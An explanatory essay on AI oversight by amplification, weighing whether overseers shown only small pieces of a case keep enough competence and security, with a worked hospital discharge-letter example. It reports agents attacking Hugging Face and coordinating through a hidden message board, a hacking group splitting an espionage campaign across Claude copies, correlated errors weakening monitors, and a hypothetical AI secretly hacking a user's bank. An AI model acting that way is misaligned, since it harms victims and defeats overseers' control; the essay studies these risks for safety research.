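# References, on-demand context and deferral for AI overseers who see only small pieces

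## Why an overseer might be shown only small pieces of a case

Amplification is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on work too large for any one person to check. It divides a case among many copies of one overseer, which then combine their answers. The overseer may be a human, or a model that has learned to answer as that human would. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, have discussed the idea since about 2016.

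In one version of the scheme, each copy may read only a few words at a time and never the whole file. This is a security measure, since a short enough input cannot contain a manipulative argument or a trick. But many value judgments depend on facts that lie far apart in a file, and an overseer who reads one fragment cannot connect them. To try to recover these judgments, copies can pass labels for content that none of them has read, request particular pieces, or hand the case to an overseer who reads everything.

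### Amplification, distillation and HCH

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the training loop. A human receives a question, asks the current version of a model a few subquestions that would help, and then writes an answer. This amplification step is slow because every answer takes many calls to the model. Distillation then trains the model to give, in one call, the answer that the human and model reached together. The improved model serves as the helper in the next round. At first the model answers at random and the human does all the work. The model then learns to give the answers the human can give unaided, which lets the human manage slightly harder questions, and the model learns those in turn.

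*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a non-profit that studied how people divide up reasoning, gives a small example: "What is 351 × 5019?" An overseer that cannot work this out in one step can ask one copy of itself for 351 × 5000 and another for 351 × 19, then add the answers, 1,755,000 and 6,669. The second copy might split its share again, into 351 × 20 minus 351. No one does more than one easy step, and the copy working on 351 × 19 never learns what the original question was.

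If every copy can consult further copies, with no limit on the number of calls, the result is an imagined tree that Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can run this tree, but it describes what amplification would reach with unlimited computation. It also divides the safety problem into whether the tree itself would give trustworthy answers and whether a trained model would stay close to the tree.

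Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on five algorithmic puzzles. One used a permutation, a rule that sends each of up to 64 elements to another. The task was to find where a given element lands after many applications of the rule. The overseer split the problem in half by asking where the element lands after half the steps, then where that second element lands after the other half. The overseer could look up a single application of the rule but never saw the whole permutation. On all five puzzles the model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the overseer, while ordinary training used tens of millions of labelled examples.

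That is a good result for splitting, but the "overseer" was a hand-written program, and a permutation puzzle requires no value judgments. The paper's sketch of a realistic task, comparing two designs for a city's transit system, is harder because it does require them. Separate copies can estimate cost, usefulness and risk, but someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for another. The experiments did not test the hope that a model would learn to make such judgments along the way.

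In the paper, the overseer is shown small parts because the whole can be too large for one person to take in, as with a hundred-page design document. Christiano's other reason, given in separate essays, is that a large input can carry an attack.

### Attacks, and why more copies do not stop them

An attack is an input that makes an overseer stop judging honestly or helpfully. It might be a clever argument for sabotaging the group, a threat, or a phrase that happens to trigger a breakdown nobody foresaw.

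Christiano distinguishes attacks from bad luck, such as a destructive urge that strikes a person one day in a million. Extra copies of the person help with bad luck. If each copy fails independently one time in a thousand, a majority vote of three fails about three times in a million. The vote doesn't help against an attack, because an argument that persuades one copy will persuade them all. A large tree of copies can make matters worse, since copies read one another's answers and a corrupted copy can put the argument in its own.

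Different overseers might do better than identical ones, but the errors of different AI models are correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a measure that corrects for accuracy.

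The pattern also holds for models that work in different ways. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied Jev, a grading model that returns only probabilities over permitted answers and writes no reasoning. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, ordinary language models gave the same answer as Jev in 96.0% of verdicts, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

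No attacker designed these mistakes, and some of the models' agreement may come from rating conventions that nobody had explained to them. An input built to fool one model may not fool another. Still, a second model from a different maker is less independent of the first than you would expect.

A recent incident looks more like contagion. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Anderson, 2026, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). The agents left each other messages on a hidden board, and one agent's written reasoning cited its peers' actions as grounds to carry on. Anderson concludes that when one instance of a model goes wrong in some context, others are likely to follow, and recommends monitors from a different family of models. It is unclear how much the messages influenced the agents, because an agent probably had to be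 looking for ways to cheat before it would find the board.

### Christiano's hope, and two guesses

If copies cannot outvote an attack, perhaps they can avoid ever reading one. Christiano's argument runs like this:

1. Rank questions by complexity, meaning roughly how many questions one would have to draw at random before this one came up.
2. Among all the attacks that work on a single overseer, one is the simplest. Any question simpler than that is safe.
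3. Let the group split each question into simpler ones, and split those again, down to questions too simple to divide.
4. Suppose the group can always get below the complexity of the simplest attack. Then an attack that arrives from outside reaches the individual copies only as harmless fragments.
5. To corrupt the group, an attacker now needs something more complex than the attack that works on one overseer. Treat the whole group as the new overseer and repeat, and the simplest attack grows more complex each round, until nobody could find it.

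How much each round adds depends on how much of the original question a fragment leaves out. Christiano offered all this as a conditional hope, and later added that the splitting procedure he had in mind could not work on its own.

One of his conditions, that a group behaves well whenever each member does, is doubtful. Anderson describes a hacking group that used Claude, Anthropic's model, to break an espionage campaign into innocent-looking tasks and then gave those tasks to other copies of Claude, which each saw only a piece of the campaign. Showing an overseer only small pieces protects it from tricks, but also prevents it from noticing what the pieces add up to.

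It is unclear how simple questions must be to rule out attacks. Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10<sup>8</sup> questions would contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10<sup>30</sup>. He did not know where between the two attacks would begin. The lower number is based on what people could test. One person writing a question every 30 seconds, full time, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. Christiano supposed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does. On that assumption, a year's work by ten people is equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random questions, a range that includes 10<sup>8</sup> but is far below 10<sup>30</sup>. Both of Christiano's numbers are guesses, as is the factor of 10 to 1,000.

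Singling out one input from a set of 10<sup>8</sup> takes about 27 bits, or yes-or-no answers, and singling out one from 10<sup>30</sup> takes about 100. William Saunders, who wrote several analyses of the scheme, converted these sizes into things a person might look at. The smaller is enough for 6 pixels of a coarse grey image, 5 arbitrary lowercase letters, or a 2-word phrase from a vocabulary of 10,000. The larger is enough for 24 pixels, 20 letters, or a 7-word phrase.

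Saunders also gave a figure of 10 to 38 words for typical English, which looks too high. That figure follows if each word carries 2.62 bits, but in Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, 2.62 bits is the figure per letter. A word carries 11.82 bits, which gives about 2 to 8 words. Words in running text carry fewer bits, because a reader can guess much of the next word from the last few. Mahoney, in *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, cites Shannon's range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character for people guessing a text as they go. At five and a half characters a word, counting the space, the lower limit becomes 4 to 8 words and the upper limit 14 to 30. So the size that Christiano thought probably safe is a phrase, or at most a short sentence.

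### Low-bandwidth and high-bandwidth overseers

Saunders pointed out that readers of Christiano had two different overseers in mind. A high-bandwidth overseer spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and reads as much of the material as that time allows, including the copies' answers. The main requirement is that this person is trying to help. A low-bandwidth overseer is allowed to see only inputs from a small set that someone can check in advance. The restriction covers answers from other copies as well as the original question, because a corrupted copy could otherwise send an attack back up the tree.

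Many people find amplification plausible because they picture the first kind, in which sensible people each use ordinary common sense on a manageable task. Christiano's optimism about security depends on the second kind. Saunders warned against adding these two sources of confidence together.

His lookup-table argument shows how much they differ. If an overseer can receive only a finite number of inputs, one could in principle record its response to every input in advance and replace it with the resulting table. For 10<sup>8</sup> inputs, at Christiano's rate of 200,000 a year, filling in the table would take about 500 person-years, which is a lot of work but not an absurd amount. Even if a human remains the overseer, they do nothing the table could not do. Anyone who doubts that consulting a fixed table a vast number of times could accomplish some task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth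 overseers could accomplish it.

Simple rules applied often enough can compute a great deal, as the permutation puzzle shows, so the argument doesn't prove any task impossible. But it does rule out appealing to common sense. Someone has to put the good judgment into the table beforehand, as explicit rules for dividing questions and combining answers. Wei Dai, a longtime critic of the scheme, objected that this puts the burden back on researchers, who must foresee the important problems of reasoning before the system runs. Saunders partly agreed, but thought a large table could include many extra checks, such as entries for misspelled questions and for questions meant only to catch errors.

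Christiano accepted that low-bandwidth overseers would lose abilities. If no translator may read a whole sentence, translation gets worse, and if the work is split finely enough, the group may know only that one should consult a dictionary. He thought this tolerable as long as the group could still learn from outside sources, including human experts. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Wei Dai worries that knowing how to be helpful may be as hard to divide into small pieces as translation is. A commenter on the essay wrote that overseers with more information could be competent but might stop trying to help, while overseers with a tightly restricted set of questions could keep trying to help but be bad at it. The commenter was unsure whether any point in between gives enough competence and enough commitment to helping.

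### The discharge letter

In an invented case, a patient has left hospital, and the patient's sister asks for the discharge letter, the hospital's summary of the treatment. The file lists her as carer. It holds 40 one-sentence records, two of which matter. According to record 12, consent was withdrawn on a form, and according to record 31, the patient's partner signed that form.

| Records the overseer has read | Right answer on that evidence |
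|---|---|
| Neither 12 nor 31 | Send |
| 12 only | Refuse |
| 31 only | Send |
| Both | Ask the patient |

Without either record, the sister's listing as carer is enough to decide the case. Record 12 alone suggests that the patient no longer wants the information sent, while Record 31 alone shows a partner's signature on a form, which is no reason to hold back a letter. Together they raise the possibility that the patient never withdrew consent, so the decent thing to do is ask.

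Suppose 40 low-bandwidth copies each read one record from the file and report whether it bears on the request. The copy with record 12 answers "refuse". The copy with record 31 answers that its record has no bearing, which is correct given what it knows. The overseer who collects the reports sees one objection and refuses, which is the wrong decision even though every copy did its job properly. Even this arrangement is lenient, since a ten-word record carries about 118 bits at Shannon's rate per word, more than the size Christiano thought was probably unsafe.

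A high-bandwidth overseer reads the 40 sentences in a few minutes and asks the patient. But the overseer also reads everything else in the file, so anyone who can add a record can write to the overseer directly, at any length the file allows.

Each repair starts from the low-bandwidth overseer and restores some of the competence lost by limiting its input. Two questions apply to every repair. The first is how much competence it restores, including whether the overseer's answer changes from "refuse" to "ask the patient" and how often that would happen in other cases where the relevant facts are in different pieces. The second is what an attacker can now influence that the small inputs had kept out of reach.

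## What competence at value judgments requires, and how much of it depends on context

An overseer has normative competence to the extent that it reaches the value judgment a well-informed, careful person would reach after reading the whole case. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger sense of moral competence that also requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current language models lack it. The definition used here concerns only verdicts, so an overseer could lack those qualities and still correctly tell the hospital to ask the patient.

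Reaching a good verdict takes at least four abilities: understanding the request, noticing that a fact matters, weighing facts against each other, and knowing when one's own judgment is unreliable. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) graded language models on a similar list: picking out the relevant features of a case, weighting them, saying why they matter, combining them into a verdict and spotting missing information. It did not test whether a model understood the request, since every case came with the same five questions.

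### The four abilities in the discharge-letter case

If the sister will be giving the patient tablets that evening, she may need the list of medicines rather than the letter itself, and a call from a nurse could serve her just as well. A group that begins by asking 40 copies "does this record bear on sending the letter?" has taken the request literally before anyone opens the file.

Noticing is the ability that fails most visibly, but the copy with record 31 did not overlook anything, because the partner's signature matters only to a reader who knows what the form was for.

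An overseer who has both records still has to weigh them. Sending the letter might reveal something the patient wanted kept private, while refusing might leave a carer without instructions. Asking the patient mostly avoids both harms, but only if the patient can answer and the tablets can wait. Other facts in the file could change the overseer's view of either condition.

The copy with record 12 has a good reason to refuse and no sign that anything is missing. To answer "refuse, unless someone else signed the form", it would already need to know that relatives sometimes sign such forms. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 studies of moral competence in language models and found only three that tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information. Only one study gave the model a raw stream of information and left it to find the relevant details.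 In almost all the others, the model got a short, tidy case whose writer had already picked out many of those details.

### Wei Dai's argument that small pieces cannot call up tacit knowledge

Wei Dai's 2018 essay *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* gives a reason to expect low-bandwidth overseers to do badly at all of this. "Corrigible" here describes an AI that tries to help its user and keeps the user in control. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

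1. To split a request into parts in a helpful way, an overseer must know a great deal about language, about people and about what helping involves.
2. Much of this knowledge is tacit. People use it without being able to state it, so they cannot write it out as rules.
3. Tacit knowledge responds only to the kind of input from which the person learned it, which here means whole requests with some background on whoever is asking.
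4. A low-bandwidth overseer never receives an input of that kind.
5. The copies therefore cannot use much of what they know, and adding more copies does not help, because every copy has the same restriction.

A bilingual person can translate a French sentence into English without being able to state the rules they follow, which is why translation suffers when no one is allowed to read a whole sentence. Wei Dai thinks helping a user works the same way, through skills that people can't explain. A good assistant forms a picture of the user, uses it to work out what the request means, and then balances the request against the user's values and control over events.

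An overseer who lacks this knowledge may not notice the loss. Many sentences have two meanings, and a person with a shallow grasp of the language often sees only one. Wei Dai expected the group to take requests too literally without realizing it.

In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai gave the example of a user who asks an AI to make some money. The AI breaks into the user's bank without leaving a trace because it never learned that the user thinks this is wrong, which any human assistant would have known.

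The third premise seems the weakest. Tacit knowledge often works on fragments, as when a native speaker hears that a four-word phrase is slightly off. It is an empirical question how much of a person's sense of what is decent works this way, and both sides wanted experiments. Saunders suggested that a community of AI researchers, given a long time, might train an overseer and its assistants to find ambiguities that one person with 15 minutes would miss.

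Wei Dai replied that people who cannot use their native abilities are acting as "human transistors", carrying out an algorithm by hand. He asked why researchers who could write such an algorithm wouldn't just run it on a computer. Christiano gave two reasons. The first was that the algorithm might work but be hopelessly slow, in which case amplification and distillation could produce a fast approximation. The second was that even a person restricted to small inputs can express far more than hand-written code. He thought the first reason was more important, which fits his view that the low-bandwidth overseer might be an explicit procedure with no human in it.

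### Christiano's reply, and what each conceded

Christiano classed the bank hack as a failure of competence, not of intent. He cares about why the AI left no trace. If it hid the hack because it knew the user would object and correct it, it was working against the user's control, which is the behavior he wants to rule out. If it did not know the user would mind, it made a mistake. Training might reliably prevent an AI from actively hiding from correction, but no AI will ever know every fact that bears on what its user wants. Christiano added that a competent AI would avoid this particular mistake anyway.

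His plan had three parts. The first was to make sure the AI never works against correction. The second was to find out whether this creates a "basin of attraction", in which people's corrections steer an AI that starts out roughly helpful toward good outcomes. The third was to make sure the AI is competent enough to start inside the basin. He did not think an error like the bank hack was severe enough to push the AI out.

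This plan requires fairly little of the low-bandwidth overseers at the start. Christiano hoped to find or build a "core", a limited set of simple questions with good ways of answering them. As it is amplified, the core must not start optimizing for something harmful, and it must get better, including at modeling the user, detecting ambiguity and judging when more information is worth getting. He was not optimistic about finding a core that was already good at these things.

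A group can begin harmful optimization even when every copy answers honestly. Suppose one copy asks what the user wants and receives an imperfect description. Another then asks, "What behavior is best according to those values?" The group is now optimizing for the imperfect description, and a user who tries to correct it becomes an obstacle. Christiano proposed asking instead what one should do given that the description is only a best guess. Similarly, a copy that asks for the fastest way to make toast should also ask about the drawbacks of each method. He thought a whole computation could probably be carried out this way, but was not sure.

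Saunders placed the bank hack under this heading. He thought the AI had an approximate model of the user's morals and optimized for it too hard, so the result fit the model but not the user's actual morals. To avoid that, the AI needs to understand a general lesson about approximate goals, but it doesn't need detailed knowledge of the user. If Saunders is right, the hack is a failure of intent after all, and the boundary Christiano's reply depends on is hard to draw even in the example chosen to illustrate it.

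Wei Dai wrote that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. He had thought it required near-human skill at modeling the user, and he added a note to the essay. Christiano said his public writing had invited this reading. He called the objection reasonable but not decisive, and agreed that reliably detecting ambiguities and errors was "out of reach" for a small core. He also accepted that an AI could try to do what its user wants and still make a catastrophic moral mistake.

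Wei Dai and Christiano still disagreed about how dangerous an AI would be if it modeled people much worse than a typical human does. Wei Dai thought it would have to either refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano answered that modeling the user is only one of many things that make an assistant safe or dangerous. He also doubted that an AI trained this way would still be worse at modeling the user by the time its general abilities reached human level.

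The wrong refusal in the discharge-letter case is the kind of error Christiano was willing to accept. No copy meant any harm, and the sister can complain. But somebody has to notice the mistake before it can be corrected, and anyone who checked the log of this decision would find 40 honest answers and one sensible-looking summary. If the group had wrongly sent the letter to someone the patient feared, the patient might have found out too late. Christiano's reply makes lost competence less frightening, but it doesn't settle how much competence the group can safely lose.

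### Holism about reasons

Wei Dai's argument concerns how people store what they know. A debate in moral philosophy raises a related problem about the facts themselves. Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a fact that favors an act in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses a funny remark to illustrate how reasons depend on context. A remark's humor is usually a reason to make it. If the remark would also be offensive, its humor may no longer be a reason at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. Philosophers call the offensiveness a defeater. A receptive audience is an enabler, because the humor would not be a reason without it, though the audience is not itself a reason to make the remark. Other facts strengthen or weaken a reason. For example,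 the humor is a stronger reason if the remark would lift an unduly somber mood.

Record 31 cancels, or at least weakens, the reason in record 12, but it is not itself a reason to send the letter.

This causes trouble for any group that scores each fact separately and adds the scores. Suppose a positive total means "send", a negative total means "refuse" and zero means "ask". The sister's listing as carer scores +2 and the withdrawn consent −5. If the copy with record 31 honestly scores it 0, the total is −3 and the group refuses. If the copy scores it +3, the total is zero and the group asks, which is right for this file. In another file, the patient told a nurse in person not to inform the sister, and the partner signed only a form for lost property. The same three scores would make the group ask the patient a question they have already answered. The right score for the signature depends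 on what else is in the file.

Dancy took holism to support particularism, the view that moral thought does not depend on a stock of principles. Generalists, who think it does depend on principles, reply that a principle can include conditions, such as "withdrawn consent is a reason to refuse, unless someone else signed the withdrawal". Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, and separately Pekka Väyrynen, argue that enablers and defeaters may follow patterns that one could write down. McKeever and Ridge cite Kant as a holist whose ethics rests on principles, since he held that a person's happiness counts in favor of an act only when pursuing it is consistent with the moral law.

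Dancy answered that if holism is true, any principles that happened to fit would be "cosmic accidents". Particularists say that no finite rule takes you from the reasons in a case to the verdict. Selim Berker objected that without such a rule, it is unclear what it means for a fact to "count in favor" of anything. McKeever and Ridge add that people could not judge new cases well unless reasons, enablers and defeaters were finite in number and behaved regularly.

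If the generalists are right, researchers could help low-bandwidth overseers by turning each defeater into a short question, such as "who signed the form?", and having one copy ask it whenever another reports withdrawn consent. If Dancy is right, no finite list of such questions will be enough, and some cases will always need a reader who sees the relevant facts together.

But a principle can exist without anyone being able to state it. People can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, although few could give the rule. Generalists use this comparison to show that quick, perception-like judgment is compatible with underlying principles. Wei Dai's argument therefore doesn't depend on Dancy's, because if the principles are tacit, a table of responses would be as hard to write as if there were none, at least until someone worked them out.

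### Experiments on added context

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) measured how much small additions to a case change a language model's moral choice. They took 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a common moral rule, such as "do not kill", and added up to three kinds of context to each: a statement of the good the rule-breaking would do, a vivid description of suffering, and a change that made the person affected a family member. The available actions and their physical consequences stayed the same. Each of 22 models answered every version 60 times, with varied question wording and option order.

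Nearly all the models moved toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that followed the rules firmly in the original dilemmas moved about as far as those that did not. In a survey on 20 of the dilemmas, 132 people each saw only one version of any dilemma. People moved by 12.2 points when the case involved someone close, 10.5 when it described suffering and 8.3 when it spelled out the benefits. Most models responded most to the benefits.

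A model that agrees with people about the bare case may still respond differently from them when the context changes. GPT-4o-Mini matched the survey on 13 of the 20 original dilemmas. The rank correlation between its shifts and people's shifts, where 1 would mean the same ordering across dilemmas, was between 0.28 and 0.50 depending on the kind of context. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched the survey on only seven dilemmas, but its shifts correlated better with people's for two of the three kinds of context, at 0.52 and 0.61. These correlations are rough because they rest on at most 20 dilemmas, but testing an overseer on stripped-down cases still looks like a poor way to predict what it will do with full ones.

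Some of the movement is probably good judgment, since most people think that family ties and prevented deaths matter. But irrelevant context moves models too. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, unrelated stories, such as one about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral questions. In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B more than 30 points less likely to choose the decent option. When unpleasant stories were compared with a neutral one, the largest drop in any model was a little over 10 points, so much of the effect came from adding any story at all.

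Three of the four models in that experiment were very small, with three or four billion parameters. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was larger and showed no significant shift on either task that involved judging other people's behavior. Newer models also look steadier. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. They repeated the request after adding Shaw and colleagues' stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat.

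Clutter often changed the number of features the models listed but mostly left their content the same. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, each model's lists for the clean and cluttered versions of a case scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The measure can detect failure, since a much weaker model fell to about the level of unrelated cases under several kinds of clutter. However, a model that gave the same bland list every time would also score well, and a model can name the same features and still choose differently.

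This result is more hopeful than the one in *Discerning What Matters* a year earlier, where human raters compared answers from six models with the best answers from members of the public. On 12 published cases, four models did better than the public at picking out what mattered. The researchers then used 12 new cases that avoided morally loaded wording and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. On these, three models did significantly worse than the public and none did better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from winning about 53% of comparisons with the public's answers to about 41%. No model was significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion, which suggests that the models mainly had trouble noticing and weighing what mattered.

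For the repairs, these results mean that extra context can help or harm, depending on what it is and who reads it. An overseer built on a strong 2026 model will probably cope with harmless clutter, but text written to manipulate it is a much harder test. None of the four studies divided the relevant facts among different readers. Sauter and Schirmer changed one factor at a time, so they could not observe one fact changing the force of another. Their subjects also had to choose between two actions and could not stop and ask. We therefore cannot tell from these experiments how much competence a low-bandwidth overseer loses in cases like the discharge letter.

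### The share of the gap restored

To compare repairs, one needs a number for how much competence each brings back. Give the same set of cases to a low-bandwidth overseer, a high-bandwidth overseer and the repaired version, and score all three against the same answers. Then:

share of the gap restored = (repaired − low) / (high − low)

A repair that achieves nothing scores 0, and one that matches the high-bandwidth overseer scores 1. Suppose that out of 100 cases, the low-bandwidth overseer gets 62 right, the high-bandwidth overseer gets 86, and the repaired overseer gets 74. The repair recovers 12 of the 24 lost cases, so it scores 0.5.

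Burns and colleagues introduced a ratio of this form, called "performance gap recovered", in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones and measured how close the strong models came to the level they reach when trained on correct answers. On standard language tasks, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap. They usually recovered about a tenth when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to a value judgment.

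The ratio becomes unstable when the two overseers' scores are close. If they score 86 and 88, one case more or less changes the ratio by 0.5. The ratio is meaningless if there is no gap to recover. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), the supposedly weak model scored 89.4% on a set of everyday moral judgments, while the supposed upper limit scored 86.5%. Anyone who uses the ratio should report the three scores alongside it.

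A harder problem is that accuracy needs an answer key, and on many value questions careful people disagree. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of their 69 studies scored models against reference answers, while only ten asked whether a verdict was one that reasonable people could accept. In the invented example, suppose a panel of careful readers agrees on 70 of the cases and splits six to four on the other 30, and the key records the majority view each time. Two different repairs could then both score 74:

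| Overseer | Right on the 70 agreed cases | With the majority on the 30 disputed cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-bandwidth | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Repair A | 62 | 12 | 74 |
| Repair B | 56 | 18 | 74 |
| High-bandwidth | 68 | 18 | 86 |

Repair A corrects 12 plain mistakes. Repair B corrects six, and in six more cases it replaces one defensible view with another that is more popular. Both restore half of the gap. If either view counts as right in the disputed cases, and each overseer always takes one of the two, the total is 80 with no repair, 92 with repair A and 86 with repair B, against a target of 98. Repair A then restores two thirds of the gap and repair B one third.

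The choice of panel also matters. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested models that learn to score answers as people would. The best training method matched a model trained on correct labels when both were tested on the kind of preferences the method had trained on. On other sets of preferences, it fell short by 5.45 points on average, almost entirely because the preferences had changed. A repair that closes most of the gap by one hospital's standards might close much less of it by another's.

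Researchers without a panel could use the high-bandwidth overseer's verdicts as the answer key. That overseer would then score 100% by definition, and a repair would get credit for reproducing its mistakes, including any that an attacker caused.

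## Passing references instead of content

An overseer allowed to read only a phrase can still work on a whole file if labels stand in for the rest. One copy of the overseer can ask another "does record #12 mention consent?" and pass the answer to a third without reading the record or the answer. Programmers call a label like "#12" a pointer. Christiano built a scheme for overseers around this idea, called meta-execution, which he hoped would make a group more capable than its members and harder to attack.

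### How meta-execution works

In meta-execution, the copies decide a case through a long series of small steps. At each step, one copy answers a question like "what should happen next?"

They work on messages. A message is a short text that can contain references to other messages or to copies. Christiano labels references with colors, so the list 4, 9, 2 might become "the list with first element [green] and remaining elements [purple]", where [green] stands for 4 and [purple] for a further message about 9 and 2. A tree of such messages can represent an object of any size. The first copy sees only the root of the tree, for instance "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", and does not know what the two colors stand for. It can then do four things:

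1. Look at a message by opening its reference.
2. Create a new copy and receive a reference to it.
3. Send a message to a copy and see the reply. The message can include references that the sender has never opened.
4. Reply to whoever began this piece of work, which ends it.

Messages never change, so a copy that asks for [purple] in sorted order gets a new reference, [black], and [purple] still stands for the unsorted list. Copies don't change either. If you ask copy A a question, you get an answer and a reference to a new copy, A′, which remembers the exchange, while A does not. If copies could alter shared material, each would have to know who else relied on it and for what. Because messages are fixed, a copy only has to reply well to the question it was asked, which Ought describes as returning whatever most helps the copy that asked.

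A budget keeps the process from running forever. The first copy might start with 10<sup>9</sup> operations. Each look and each message uses one operation, and a sender must also give the recipient part of its own budget. The recipient may return what it does not use. A copy with no budget left must reply at once, though it can reply with a request for more and an explanation.

The final reply may itself be a tree too large for anyone to read, so the system reads it through small questions. It asks what text to output, what the first character is, and what that character's number is in the standard computer code. It then asks whether the number is zero and whether it is even. If the text is "ask the patient", the first character is "a", number 97. Halving the number, rounding down, and repeating the last two questions until it reaches zero gives odd, even, even, even, even, odd, odd, which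 identifies the number. If a copy answers a yes-or-no question with anything else, the system asks again.

Christiano summarized the scheme as HCH, plus this style of programming, plus "a level of indirection". Donovan, in *What does meta execution without indirection look like*, asked what the indirection was for and guessed that the tree of copies supplies most of the capability and the indirection most of the security. Ought's description fits that guess. With indirection, the first copy reads "What action should we take in context #1?" instead of the user's question. Here #1 is "the question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3", and so on down to single letters. If reading the whole question would make an overseer malfunction, perhaps no copy has to read all of it.

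References also make subquestions simpler, in Christiano's sense that you would expect to draw them sooner at random. "When did [a] happen?" could come up while somebody is asking whether [a] caused the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. In *Universality and security amplification*, he estimated how much a subquestion has to leave out. Let µ(Q) be the chance that a random draw produces question Q. Suppose that half of all draws work by taking a random question and then picking one of the N subquestions it leads to. Then:

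µ(subquestion) ≥ (sum of µ over all questions that lead to it) / 2N

The subquestion is therefore simpler than any parent question that contributes less than 1/(2N) of the sum. If each question leads to 16 subquestions, the threshold is 1/32, so a subquestion must leave out about 5 bits. "Did this patient's sister ask for this letter?" leaves out almost nothing, whereas "Who signed [a]?" could have come from thousands of different cases. Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity would need replacing.

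### Ought's Patchwork

Ought's *Patchwork* is a program that lets people try this kind of work at a command line. A person sees a question, a scratchpad for notes, the subquestions so far, and a reference to the previous state of the work. The question, notes and subquestions start unlocked, meaning their text is visible. The answers start locked, so the answer to the first subquestion appears only as $a1. The record of how someone reached that answer appears only as $w1.

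The person can ask a subquestion, rewrite the scratchpad, unlock a reference, or reply. Unlocking a reference produces a new view of the work that shows the referenced content, and the program may give this view to someone else.

A question can refer to a locked answer before that answer exists. Someone can write "who signed the form?", "is $a1 the patient?" and "given $a2, what should we do?" all at once, and has to wait only when they unlock the third answer. This becomes a problem when the first question has no answer, because the second then becomes something like "is [I can't answer that question] the patient?" Ought suggested preparing two continuations, one for success and one for failure, and starting with the more likely one. The program also lacks budgets, so it needs a special check against endless loops.

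Patchwork assumes that a person always responds to the same view in the same way, so it can store and reuse responses. This works especially well with references. To find the length of a list, a person needs only two responses: reply 0 if the list is empty, and otherwise ask for the length of the remainder and add one. The program can then measure a list of any length by itself, because the person chose both responses without seeing any of the elements.

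Anyone can read the questions and answers in the tree of work afterwards, but Patchwork keeps no recoverable log of what people unlocked. If a copy reports that record 31 is irrelevant to a request, the tree does not show whether the copy read record 31 or replied without looking. It also does not show who read a given record, which would matter if the record later turned out to contain an attack.

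### A sentence that nobody reads

Wei Dai said he needed better intuitions about how meta-execution worked, and asked Christiano to try it on a sentence with a subtle ambiguity. It begins "Some of the undisciplined children in his class" and continues "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". It could mean that some of the undisciplined children had this trouble and others did not, or that the undisciplined children tended to have it. Christiano sketched one path through the work:

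1. A copy receives the question "What is the meaning of the sentence with list of words {X}?" and leaves {X} unopened.
2. The list can divide into two parts in 19 places. For each, the copy asks others for the likely meanings of both parts and how plausible each meaning is.
3. For each pair of meanings, it asks what the joined phrase could mean.
4. Further copies compare the candidates. They might ask what would follow if a meaning were true, how else someone could have expressed it, and how often anyone wants to say such a thing.

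When the division falls after "class", the copy that joins the parts sees two descriptions. The first describes a noun phrase that refers to {y} and whose use implies {x}. The second describes a verb phrase that attributes {w} to its noun and whose use implies {z}. The copy correctly answers that the whole implies {x} and {z}, and that {y} satisfies {w}, without knowing that {y} has anything to do with children.

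An overseer limited to a phrase can still receive those descriptions, because the limit is on how many different inputs it might receive, and the descriptions come from a stock of templates. With 1,000 templates, a pair of descriptions carries about 20 bits, below the 27 that Christiano thought probably safe. This works only if the references take their names in a fixed order, because otherwise somebody could spell out a message in the names.

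Christiano called the full tree exponentially slow. A group that never reused an answer would ask 3<sup>19</sup>, or about 1.2 billion, questions about what a run of words means. The sentence contains only 210 different runs of consecutive words, so a group that stored its answers would ask just 210 of these questions. Neither count includes the comparisons in the last step, some of which need searches of large databases.

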